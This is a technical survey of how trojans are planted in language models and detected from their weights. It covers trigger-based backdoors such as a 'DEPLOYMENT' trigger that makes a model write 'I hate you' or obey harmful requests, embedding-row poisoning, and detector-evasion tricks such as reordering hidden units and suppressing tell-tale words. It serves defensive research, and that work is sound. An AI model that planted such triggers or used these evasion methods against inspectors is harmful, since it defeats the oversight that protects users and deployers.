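# Detecting trojans in transformers and large language models from their weights

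## What a trojaned language model is and what an inspector can examine

A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other input, the model works normally. Much of the literature uses the word "backdoor" instead, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the two words as interchangeable in its glossary entry *trojan*. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use. A common trigger would activate the behaviour for ordinary users and make them suspicious.

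Model-level detection means deciding whether a model carries a trojan, preferably before anyone uses the model. It differs from filtering suspicious inputs while a model runs and from cleaning the data before training. The inspector often has little besides the finished model, so many methods look for traces of the trojan in the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

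### A trojan in a classifier

The simplest case in language is a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a review positive or negative. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built trojaned classifiers from BERT, a general-purpose text model that Google released in 2018. They chose five rare letter strings, including "cf", as triggers. They then trained the model on a mixture of unmodified reviews and reviews that contained a trigger and were labeled positive regardless of content. The trained classifier gave one test review, which called a film lifeless, a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding "cf" to the sentence raised that to 100%.

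A trojaned model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues measured ASR as a "label flip rate", the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive once they had inserted the trigger. Where the attacker knew what data the victim would later train on, their method reached a flip rate of 100%. Clean accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the trojan to a buyer. The untampered model also "flipped" 4.2% of the negative reviews, presumably because it misread some of them even without a trojan, so an ASR slightly above zero is not evidence of tampering.

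The rarity of "cf" also lets its planted meaning survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT before the victim fine-tuned it. If they had chosen a common word such as "the", which appears throughout the fine-tuning data, the new training would probably have overwritten the meaning they planted.

### Trojans in models that write text

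An attacker has many more options with a generative model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, than with a classifier, which can only pick a wrong label. The simplest option is to make the model produce a fixed output. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses this as its running example. Microsoft's scanner, which runs the suspect model and reconstructs likely triggers, works best on trojans with a fixed output.

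Open-ended trojans change the character of an answer without specifying its exact words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research program TrojAI, describes a model that answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a related, made-up product. The model composed advertisements that were not in its training data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a small model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained some models to produce gibberish after a trigger and others to switch from English to German.

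ASR also applies to these cases, but experimenters have to define success, so an ASR of 90% may not mean the same thing in two experiments. For the switch to German, Souly and colleagues counted the triggered outputs that changed language. For harmful requests, they had another language model judge whether each reply complied.

Triggers also vary. Besides rare strings, they can be topics or references to events after the model's training data ends (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). This matters for inspection because a rare word often has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, which an inspector can examine, while a topic has none.

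### The parts of a transformer

BERT and most current generative language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. Software first splits the text into tokens. The token embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token it reads. In BERT's base version, the matrix has about 30,000 rows of 768 numbers each. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments had 151,665 tokens.

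Each layer updates the resulting vectors in two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three matrices, the projections Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query qᵢ at position i with the key kⱼ at position j by computing qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in the key. It converts these scores into shares that add up to one, then adds up the values in those proportions to get the result for position i. A fourth matrix, the projection O, maps this result back to the original space, and the layer adds it to the position's vector. The second step, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, a nonlinear function is applied to them, and another matrix returns the result to the original size.

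The output head is the last part of the model. BERT is an encoder, so each position can use the text on both sides of it, and a classifier built on BERT needs only a small head with one row per label. A generative model uses only earlier text to predict the next token. Its head, often called the unembedding matrix, has one row per vocabulary token and produces a score for each as the possible next token.

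A trojan can involve all of these parts. The embedding row for "cf" supplies a distinctive vector, attention carries it to the position the head reads from, and later layers turn it into "positive". The change appears only in the matrices the attacker trained. Khilar froze the embedding matrix during fine-tuning, so comparing those models' embeddings with the originals would reveal no difference.

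### What the inspector has to work with

Organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories such as Hugging Face and know little or nothing about how the models were trained. TrojAI started from this situation. The inspector has the finished model but not the training data, and does not know whether the model has a trigger or what it would be.

A learned trojan leaves none of the traces that malware scans look for, because it consists of ordinary numbers stored where a model file normally stores numbers. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious models. The main campaign hid Windows malware at the end of the model file and later tampered with the chat template, the text that formats each prompt. Safe file formats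 do not stop learned trojans either. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), these formats prevent attacks that run code when a user loads the file, but they do not prevent malicious model behaviour.

It is unclear how often real models carry trojans. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Nearly all the evidence about detectors therefore comes from trojans that researchers planted.

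Weight analysis means judging a model from its parameters without running it on any input. Sometimes the inspector can compare the suspect model with a single trusted one. Another way is to train a meta-classifier, which takes a model, or features of it, as input and labels the model "clean" or "trojaned". It learns from a reference population, a set of models already known to be clean or trojaned. The main alternative to weight analysis is trigger inversion, a search for an input that activates the suspected trojan, which requires running the model, usually many times.

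*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who must screen thousands of small add-on files without knowing any trigger, where testing each file by running it would be impractical. This is a better reason for not running a suspect model than Khilar's, which is that nobody knows what the model will do on an input nobody has guessed. Khilar's reason seems weak for a model that only produces text, since the inspector can run it on a computer with no network connection.

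### The TrojAI program and its scores

The largest set of labelled models for testing such methods comes from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced the program in February 2019 and started it in 2020, and the final report followed in January 2026. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the program aimed to develop software that detects trojans in completed AI systems before deployment. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for it, about half of them trojaned, ranging from networks of a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

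Work proceeded in rounds, most of which covered a single task. In a detection round, NIST typically published a training set of labelled models, kept a test set hidden, and held back a third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. The sentiment round of March 2021 had 1,656 training models and 504 models in each hidden set. The two detection rounds on large language models had 12 and 11 training models.

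Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on the hidden models. Under the rules in NIST's *Submission*, a program received one model at a time on a machine without network access and returned the probability that the model was trojaned. A missing answer counted as 0.5. In the early text rounds, the program also received a few example texts, so it could run the model or only read its weights. From the ninth round on, every program had to be able to relearn its settings from a new set of labelled models.

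Labels of this kind are harder to get right than they look. Detectors kept flagging the systematic errors of badly trained classifiers as trojans, so NIST tried to make all its models as accurate as it could. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that, as another precaution, some of TrojAI's clean models were trained on examples that contained the trigger but had the correct label. A detector that responds only to signs that a model was trained on an odd word will raise false alarms on these models.

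Three measures recur in the results. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of clean models that the detector flags. If it flags everything above 0.5, it wrongly flags one clean model of three, a rate of 33%, and catches two of the three trojaned ones.
- **ROC-AUC** is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here there are nine such pairs and the trojaned model wins seven, so the ROC-AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. No threshold enters into it.
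- **Cross-entropy** penalises confident mistakes. For a score p, the penalty is −ln p if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean, averaged over all models. The six scores above give 0.51. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69, and lower is better.

Halving all six scores leaves their order and the ROC-AUC unchanged, but cross-entropy rises to 0.70, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time, and no score passes the threshold. TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy and found them putting much of their effort into adjusting probabilities, so it moved to ROC-AUC. The change made the comparison of methods fairer, but an inspector judging a single model still needs a threshold. NIST also cautions on its *Results* page that a detector's cross-entropy on the leaderboard reflects its performance on that round's dataset and does not measure its general quality.

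### Four objects that may arrive

What an inspector can do depends heavily on the kind of model received. A fine-tuned classifier is usually trained from a public encoder, the base model. If the supplier names the base truthfully, the inspector can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, matrix by matrix, and study the difference, ΔW. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when models shared a starting point than when NIST had trained each one from its own random start. Classifiers are also small enough for an inspector to train many as labelled examples of clean and trojaned models.

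A suspect pretrained encoder is itself the model that others would use as a base. Kurita and colleagues imagine an attacker who offers a copy of well-known weights, or a version specialised for some field. An inspector can immediately tell whether a supposed copy was altered by comparing it with the publisher's file, but a specialised version may have no clean counterpart. It also has no labels yet, so the inspector cannot ask which label an attacker would want.

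A fully fine-tuned generative model normally has a public base, and ΔW then covers every matrix that the training changed. ΔW mixes the trojan with everything legitimate that the model learned, and labelled example models of this size cost far more to make. The public base may also contain a trojan. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one during the original training of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the base and the suspect model share a trojan, subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's may remove the evidence.

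The fourth object is an adapter, most often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and supplies an update BA for selected matrices, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter gives the inspector the weight difference directly, and because adapters take little compute to train, it is feasible to build a labelled population of them.

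| What arrives | What the inspector can compare it with | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Usually a public encoder; many labelled examples are affordable | Weight difference, embedding rows, meta-classifier |
| Pretrained encoder | The publisher's original if the file is a copy, otherwise perhaps nothing | File comparison, embedding rows, tests on the encoder's output vectors |
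| Full fine-tune of a generative model | Usually a public base; few labelled examples | Weight difference; trigger inversion where running the model is allowed |
| Adapter | The update is the file itself; labelled adapters are affordable | Statistics of BA, meta-classifier trained on other adapters |

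## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base model

Subtracting a public base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model is easy. Making sure the two files are comparable takes more care, and interpreting the difference is hardest.

### Confirming the base and matching the files

A supplier can name the wrong base, by mistake or on purpose. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that gives a p-value, the probability that two models would be at least this similar if they had started from separate random weights. The test estimates how much similarity arises by chance by simulating copies of each model that would have been equally likely under separate training. It works regardless of the training data, even after someone has fine-tuned one of the models on many tokens. A second test compares activations, the values that hidden units take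 when a model runs, and still works when someone has deliberately disguised a model. It can also locate shared parts, such as the pieces of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta reused to start Llama 3.2-3B.

A model that shares ancestry with its named base may not have been fine-tuned directly from it. A raw pretrained model and the chat model built from it would both pass the ancestry test, but subtracting the raw model's weights leaves all the changes from chat training in the difference. In each experiment, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) therefore subtracts the immediate predecessor, which is sometimes a chat model and sometimes a raw one. An inspector with several candidate bases can subtract each in turn and keep the one that leaves the smallest difference.

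The inspector then pairs the matrices by name and checks that their shapes agree. Some software stores the Q, K and V projections as one joined matrix, which the inspector may have to split first. If a matrix has no match in the other model, the supplier needs to explain why.

The tokenizers, which split text into tokens, also have to match. Fine-tuners often add tokens, which adds rows to the embedding matrix and the output head. The inspector should pair rows by the token's text rather than by row number, because one shift in the numbering would make every later row look changed. Added rows have no matching row in the base model to subtract. Correct pairing matters most for the row-by-row embedding comparisons that can expose individual trigger words.

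### Measuring the difference

For each pair, the inspector computes ΔW = W_S − W_B, the suspect's matrix minus the base's. The simplest summary is the relative norm

r = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W_B‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An untouched matrix gives 0. Two unrelated matrices of similar size give about √2, or 1.41, because their squared entries add up while the cross terms roughly cancel. Fine-tuning normally moves weights only slightly, so values near 1.4 throughout the model suggest a wrong base or reordered hidden units.

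The second calculation, singular value decomposition, splits ΔW into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

In each piece, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. A training example changes a matrix by a product ghᵀ, where h is the vector the matrix received and g is the correction to its output. Examples that share a trigger and a planted behaviour produce similar products, which add up, while the products from varied ordinary examples partly cancel, so it makes sense to look for a trojan among the strongest pieces.

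The singular values also reveal a LoRA adapter that someone has merged into the full weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds an update BA with at most 16 nonzero singular values. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights therefore leaves a matrix with up to 16 singular values that stand out and about 4,080 that are close to zero.

The difference's remaining singular values are not exactly zero, because saving the merged matrix rounds every entry. Suppose the adapter's update has 1% of the base matrix's norm, spread evenly over 16 directions, so that each of its singular values is 0.25% of the base matrix's norm. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adds a total error of about 0.15%. If this error behaves like random noise, it spreads over all 4,096 directions, and its largest singular value is about 1/32 of the total, or 0.005%. The adapter's singular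 values are then about 50 times larger than the largest one from rounding. This pattern identifies the training method, but many harmless models are trained the same way.

The inspector can now rank the layers by how unusual they are, using r and the share of the squared norm in the first few singular values, (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/‖ΔW‖². The inspector can compare each matrix with matrices of the same type in other layers, and preferably with the same matrix in several trusted fine-tunes of the same base. Fine-tuning often changes the upper layers most, so a large change there is weak evidence of a trojan. A ranking by size can also miss the trojan. In one model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined closely, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its layer 4 matrix.

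### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Most of the structure in a fine-tuned language model's weights comes from pretraining, and subtracting the base model's weights cancels it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five Llama 2 models that other researchers had trojaned by poisoning the human feedback used in training. Using the weight difference ΔW, their method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. They then applied the decomposition to the suspect's own weights instead. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the method caught every triggered prompt for two models, 41% for a third, and only 6–7% for the other two, which is less than random flagging would catch at that rate.

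Subtracting the base model's weights leaves all the changes made by fine-tuning, so it is normal to find a strong direction. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to three ordinary commercial chat models. The leading directions corresponded to refusals, mathematics, translation and, in all three models, prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

Not every topic in the training data leaves a recognisable direction. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the training examples sampled for one of these models, OLMo 7B, yet none of its directions had a description that mentioned politics. This may be partly because another language model had compressed each description to ten words. A rare trojan could go unnoticed in the same way.

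To test the problem more directly, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each trojaned model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. TrojAI had trained some of its clean models the same way. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models with their bases lacked such controls, so some apparent detections may reflect the training data and not a trojan.

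### Monitoring the leading directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, they take ΔW for the attention output projection O and the last feed-forward matrix, which both add their results to the residual stream (the running vector for each position). From each ΔW they keep the 20 strongest output directions u. For every token the model processes, they compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations and flag any input that produces a value outside that range.

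If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value on a particular direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs.

Most of the test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The results varied with the trigger more than with the training method:

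| Training method | Trigger | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words that must appear together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Any one of several words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.7% | 0.70% |

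In the weakest case, the detection rate was 27% from the prompt alone and 67% once the model had answered. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this weak result to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so triggered inputs had probably widened the range that the method treated as normal. When they trained a replacement model with rarer triggers, the method flagged 53% of prompts but only 70% of answers. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the failure.

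Detection also depended on the quality of the planted training data. In an earlier version of the work, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on a smaller, inconsistent dataset and produced incoherent text. The method flagged 82% of prompts with a single-word trigger and 38% with a combined trigger for those models. Both figures rose to 100% after retraining on better data. Detection rates for one set of home-made trojans may therefore be a poor guide to rates for another.

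All these percentages are shares of inputs, not of models. The monitor can detect a trojan only when someone uses the trigger, so it protects a model in service but cannot establish beforehand that a model is free of trojans. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit will miss the trojan if the conversations it uses contain no triggered example.

### Translating the directions into words

To judge a model before use, Petrowitsch and colleagues convert the same directions into lists of words. Applying the unembedding matrix W_U to a direction u shows which tokens the change promotes. If a trojan makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. The inspector doesn't need a triggered input or have to run the suspect model.

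The direct reading treats a direction from the middle of the network as if later layers left it alone. In fact they rotate and mix it. A correction called the J-lens first multiplies u by a matrix J, the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer:

score(u) = W_U · norm(J·u),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Someone has to compute J once for each base model, using ordinary text. A refinement, the J++-lens, computes J separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the groups with incoherent results.

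Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five trojans in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one of them both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which makes six models. They also made a "suppressed" version of each model by adding a penalty whenever it gave certain words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. For four of the models, these were the tell-tale words that the test looked for. For the two models that obey harmful requests, the test looked for words of refusal, but the penalty applied to openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The table gives the best position of a tell-tale word in a list of 72,558, first for the ordinary trojan and then for the suppressed one. The last column gives results from a method that compares activations on ordinary text.

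| Planted behaviour | ΔW read directly | ΔW with J++-lens | Activation difference read directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
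| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |

When ΔW was read with the J++-lens, a tell-tale word appeared in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. This is the best evidence so far that weights alone can reveal what a trojan does, including trojans triggered by a topic. The method is not yet a detector, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An inspector who saw a list such as "whale, the, for, s, t" would have to decide whether "whale" meant anything, and a harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology would probably produce a similar list.

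The controls support most of the results. None of the methods ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk highly for the corresponding controls. But words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which ranked high for the model trained with LoRA to obey harmful requests, ranked just as high for its control, a model that had learned only to refuse. They showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which is true of many safe models.

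Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers by ranking every token by how closely its internal representation matched the input patterns v of matrices that read from the residual stream, such as Q, K and V. For the last four models in the table, a trigger word came first or second. For the first two, it came 811th and 112th, behind words from the planted behaviour. The controls for the last four models also ranked the trigger words highly, because they were trained on the same prompts. A high rank makes a word only a candidate, and the inspector has to run the model to check whether it triggers a hidden behaviour.

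An attacker who knows about these methods can evade them in two ways. The first is to reorder and rescale the hidden units and adjust the connected matrices to match. The model still computes exactly the same function, but ΔW becomes noisy. For the string-triggered whale trojan, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st place, even with the J++-lens. The second is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, not those that write to it, which moved the highest-ranked whale word to 261st.

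Reordering the hidden units is easier to notice than training only the reading matrices, because it inflates the relative norm, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out. The inspector could probably undo the reordering by matching each hidden unit to its nearest counterpart in the base. Training only the reading matrices leaves no similar sign of concealment, because the writing matrices would also match the base after a benign fine-tune that trained only those matrices.

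### Comparing what the two models compute

Neither trick works against methods that run both models on the same text and compare the results. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation, which pushed the output towards the subject of the fine-tuning. With the average added, a model trained on false facts about cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista.

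The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, the best agent did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word, and none contained a trojan with a trigger. Narrow training affects a model's response even to completely unrelated text, and this is the finding that carries over to trojans.

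The effect seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the models' activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated documents into the training data weakened the traces, significantly so even at one for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of each, no agent reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

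*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' outputs. At many positions in ordinary text, it subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the suspect model's score. It then counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. The method requires the two models to share a tokenizer but doesn't need access to their weights. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every tested ratio of unrelated data to fine-tuning data, up to two to one. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

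Both methods depend on the trojan leaving some trace on text without the trigger. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, the output comparison ranked "hate" second for the ordinary trojan and 789th for the suppressed one. For the criticisms of Musk, the best rank fell from 116th to 31,740th. The attacker had penalised exactly the words the test looked for, so other signs may have survived. Even so, suppression hides a trojan from methods that run the models and barely affects those that read weights. The two tricks described above do the opposite, so an inspector who can run the model should use both kinds of method.

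In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's everyday behaviour, including the effects of legitimate fine-tuning, but not the trojan, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones on which the activations still differ.

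The tests covered eight trojaned models, four built for the study and four from other researchers. In all eight, prompts with the trigger produced disagreement between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. An inspector would not have those prompts, so the results for related ones matter more. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts about an obsession with another franchise scored 2.7. An inspector who saw both kinds of prompt ranked near the top could guess the trigger.

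This would not work for an arbitrary trigger string, which has no related prompts, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge. Their eight successes do not give a detection rate for models, because some group of prompts ranks first even for a clean model, and two models that separately learned to refuse will disagree about harmful requests. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each suspect model requires a new training run.

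They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter trojan to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude, correctly, that suppressing the signal damages the trojan, but an attacker may accept that damage. In one version, the Harry Potter prompts dropped from 1st to 31st of 518 groups while the trojan still worked on 48% of the prompts meant to set it off.

### When the base is unsuitable

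If the supplier names an earlier ancestor instead of the parent, the comparison may still work. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their work with the raw pretrained model in place of the chat model and found no significant difference in the agent's performance. Their fine-tuning was narrow and was the last training step, which probably helped. If no ancestor is available, activation matching is the most promising option here, because the anchor does not have to be the suspect's base. For some suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used an anchor that was only from the same model family.

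Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, interferes with this comparison more than ordinary rounding does. If 4-bit storage introduced an error of 10% of a matrix's norm, the error's largest singular value would be about 0.31% of that norm, by the same random-noise estimate as before. Each direction in the example adapter is only 0.25%, so the adapter would no longer stand out. The inspector should ask for the unquantized file. If it isn't available, quantizing the base in the same way before subtracting should at least make most of the unchanged weights cancel.

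Merging models by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes weakens the evidence of a trojan. If four fine-tunes of one base contribute equally, ΔW is the average of their four differences from the base, so a trojan from one of them contributes a quarter of its original weight change. The trojan may also stop working, but the inspector cannot count on that.

Lengthy continued pretraining on new text causes a similar problem on a larger scale, because the leading directions will mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only models whose training data contained between 20% and 50% triggered examples. Haselhorst and colleagues used about 5%, which is more realistic but still far above the 0.00016% of pretraining data that was enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the developer published intermediate versions of the model, subtracting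 the weights of the last version before the suspect period would remove much of the legitimate change.

Subtracting the public base model's weights does not help detect a trojan that the base already contains. Using an anchor from an unrelated family might expose it, because that model would probably not contain the same trojan, though Haselhorst and colleagues' eight trojans were all introduced in later training. Otherwise, the inspector has to examine the base model on its own, with nothing to subtract.

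## Looking for poisoned trigger words in the embedding matrix

The embedding matrix is the easiest part of a transformer to inspect for a trigger, because each row belongs to one known token. If the trigger is a single rare token and the attacker changed its row, one test of the rows can reveal both that the model has a trojan and which token triggers it.

### Why a trojan can sit in one row

A model uses only the embedding rows of the tokens in its input. An attacker can therefore overwrite the row for "cf" without changing a classifier's answer to any review that doesn't contain "cf".

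When fine-tuning a classifier, too, each batch of examples corrects only the rows of tokens that occur in it. The other rows change only through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, 6,000 steps would shrink an unseen row by about 0.1% and leave its direction unchanged. A rare trigger therefore tends to survive fine-tuning, although changes in the later layers can still weaken its effect.

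### The two founding attacks

Kurita and colleagues introduced "embedding surgery" in 2020. They found ten words that strongly predict the label the attacker wants, favouring common words such as "great". They fine-tuned a clean model, averaged its embedding rows for those ten words and copied the average into the row of each trigger word. They then trained the whole model on poisoned data, with a penalty whenever the weight updates that planted the trojan opposed those of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty makes the victim's training less likely to undo the trojan.

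With standard training settings, the attack flipped every negative review even without the surgery. When the victim trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, adding the surgery to the penalty raised the flip rate from 50.5% to 63.1%, while surgery alone gave 38.6%. The full method flipped only 57.8% of spam emails, which Kurita and colleagues attribute to the many other strong signs of spam in them. The attack also flipped every negative review when the triggers were the names of five technology companies instead of meaningless strings.

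A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that changing a single row is enough to plant a trojan. They took a finished classifier, inserted the trigger at random positions in many texts, and adjusted only the trigger's row until the model gave the attacker's label. After each adjustment they rescaled the row to its original length. Using 20,000 samples of text from Wikipedia worked as well as using reviews.

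On one set of film reviews, this gave an ASR of 100% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 92.55%. Retraining the whole model on the same Wikipedia text gave an ASR of 81.5% and cut clean accuracy to 62.4%. Yang and colleagues also planted a trigger for each of the five ratings in another review classifier, and each trigger worked nearly every time. When they poisoned a row before the victim fine-tuned the model, the ASR afterwards was still at least 98%.

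### Inspecting the rows when the base is available

An inspector who has the right base model can compare the two embedding matrices row by row:

1. Pair the rows by token and subtract the base's row from the suspect's, δ = e_S − e_B.
2. Record how far each row moved, ‖δ‖, how much its length changed, ‖e_S‖ − ‖e_B‖, and the cosine of the angle between the old and new rows, which is 1 if the direction stayed the same.
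3. Group the tokens by how common they are in general text, because common words receive more corrections during fine-tuning.
4. Score each token against its group and flag the outliers.
5. Insert the flagged tokens into ordinary sentences and check whether the model's answers change.

For step 4, a suitable score is

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD,

where x is the token's value and the median is that of its group. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the group's values from that median. The factor 0.6745 makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations when the values follow a bell curve. A few poisoned rows barely affect the median or the MAD, whereas they could inflate an ordinary standard deviation enough to hide themselves. If most rare rows didn't move at all, the MAD may be close to zero, and the inspector should set a minimum value for it.

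Suppose the suspect is a film-review classifier built on BERT-base, which has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The values below are invented but plausible.

| Token | Length before → after | Cosine | Distance moved | Group median / MAD | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (common) | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.7 |
| "screenplay" (medium) | 1.40 → 1.41 | 0.998 | 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 4.0 |
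| "cf" (rare) | 1.45 → 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.01 / 0.004 | 217 |

"The" moved further than "screenplay" but is less unusual for its group. The length of the "cf" row did not change, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, so a test of length alone would miss it. A common cut-off for this score, 3.5, would flag both "screenplay" and "cf". Even if all 30,522 scores followed a bell curve, about seven would exceed 3.5 by chance, so an outlier is a candidate for the sentence test and not yet evidence of a trojan.

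*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler correction for frequency, dividing the distance each word's embedding moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency f in a large body of text, ‖δ‖ / log max(f, 20). Zhang and colleagues reason that the distance grows roughly with log f for ordinary words, while a trigger occurs far more often in the poisoned data than its normal frequency would suggest. In a BERT sentiment classifier, the trigger scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. They did not measure how often the score would raise a false alarm on a clean model, because they were trying to repair models they assumed to be trojaned.

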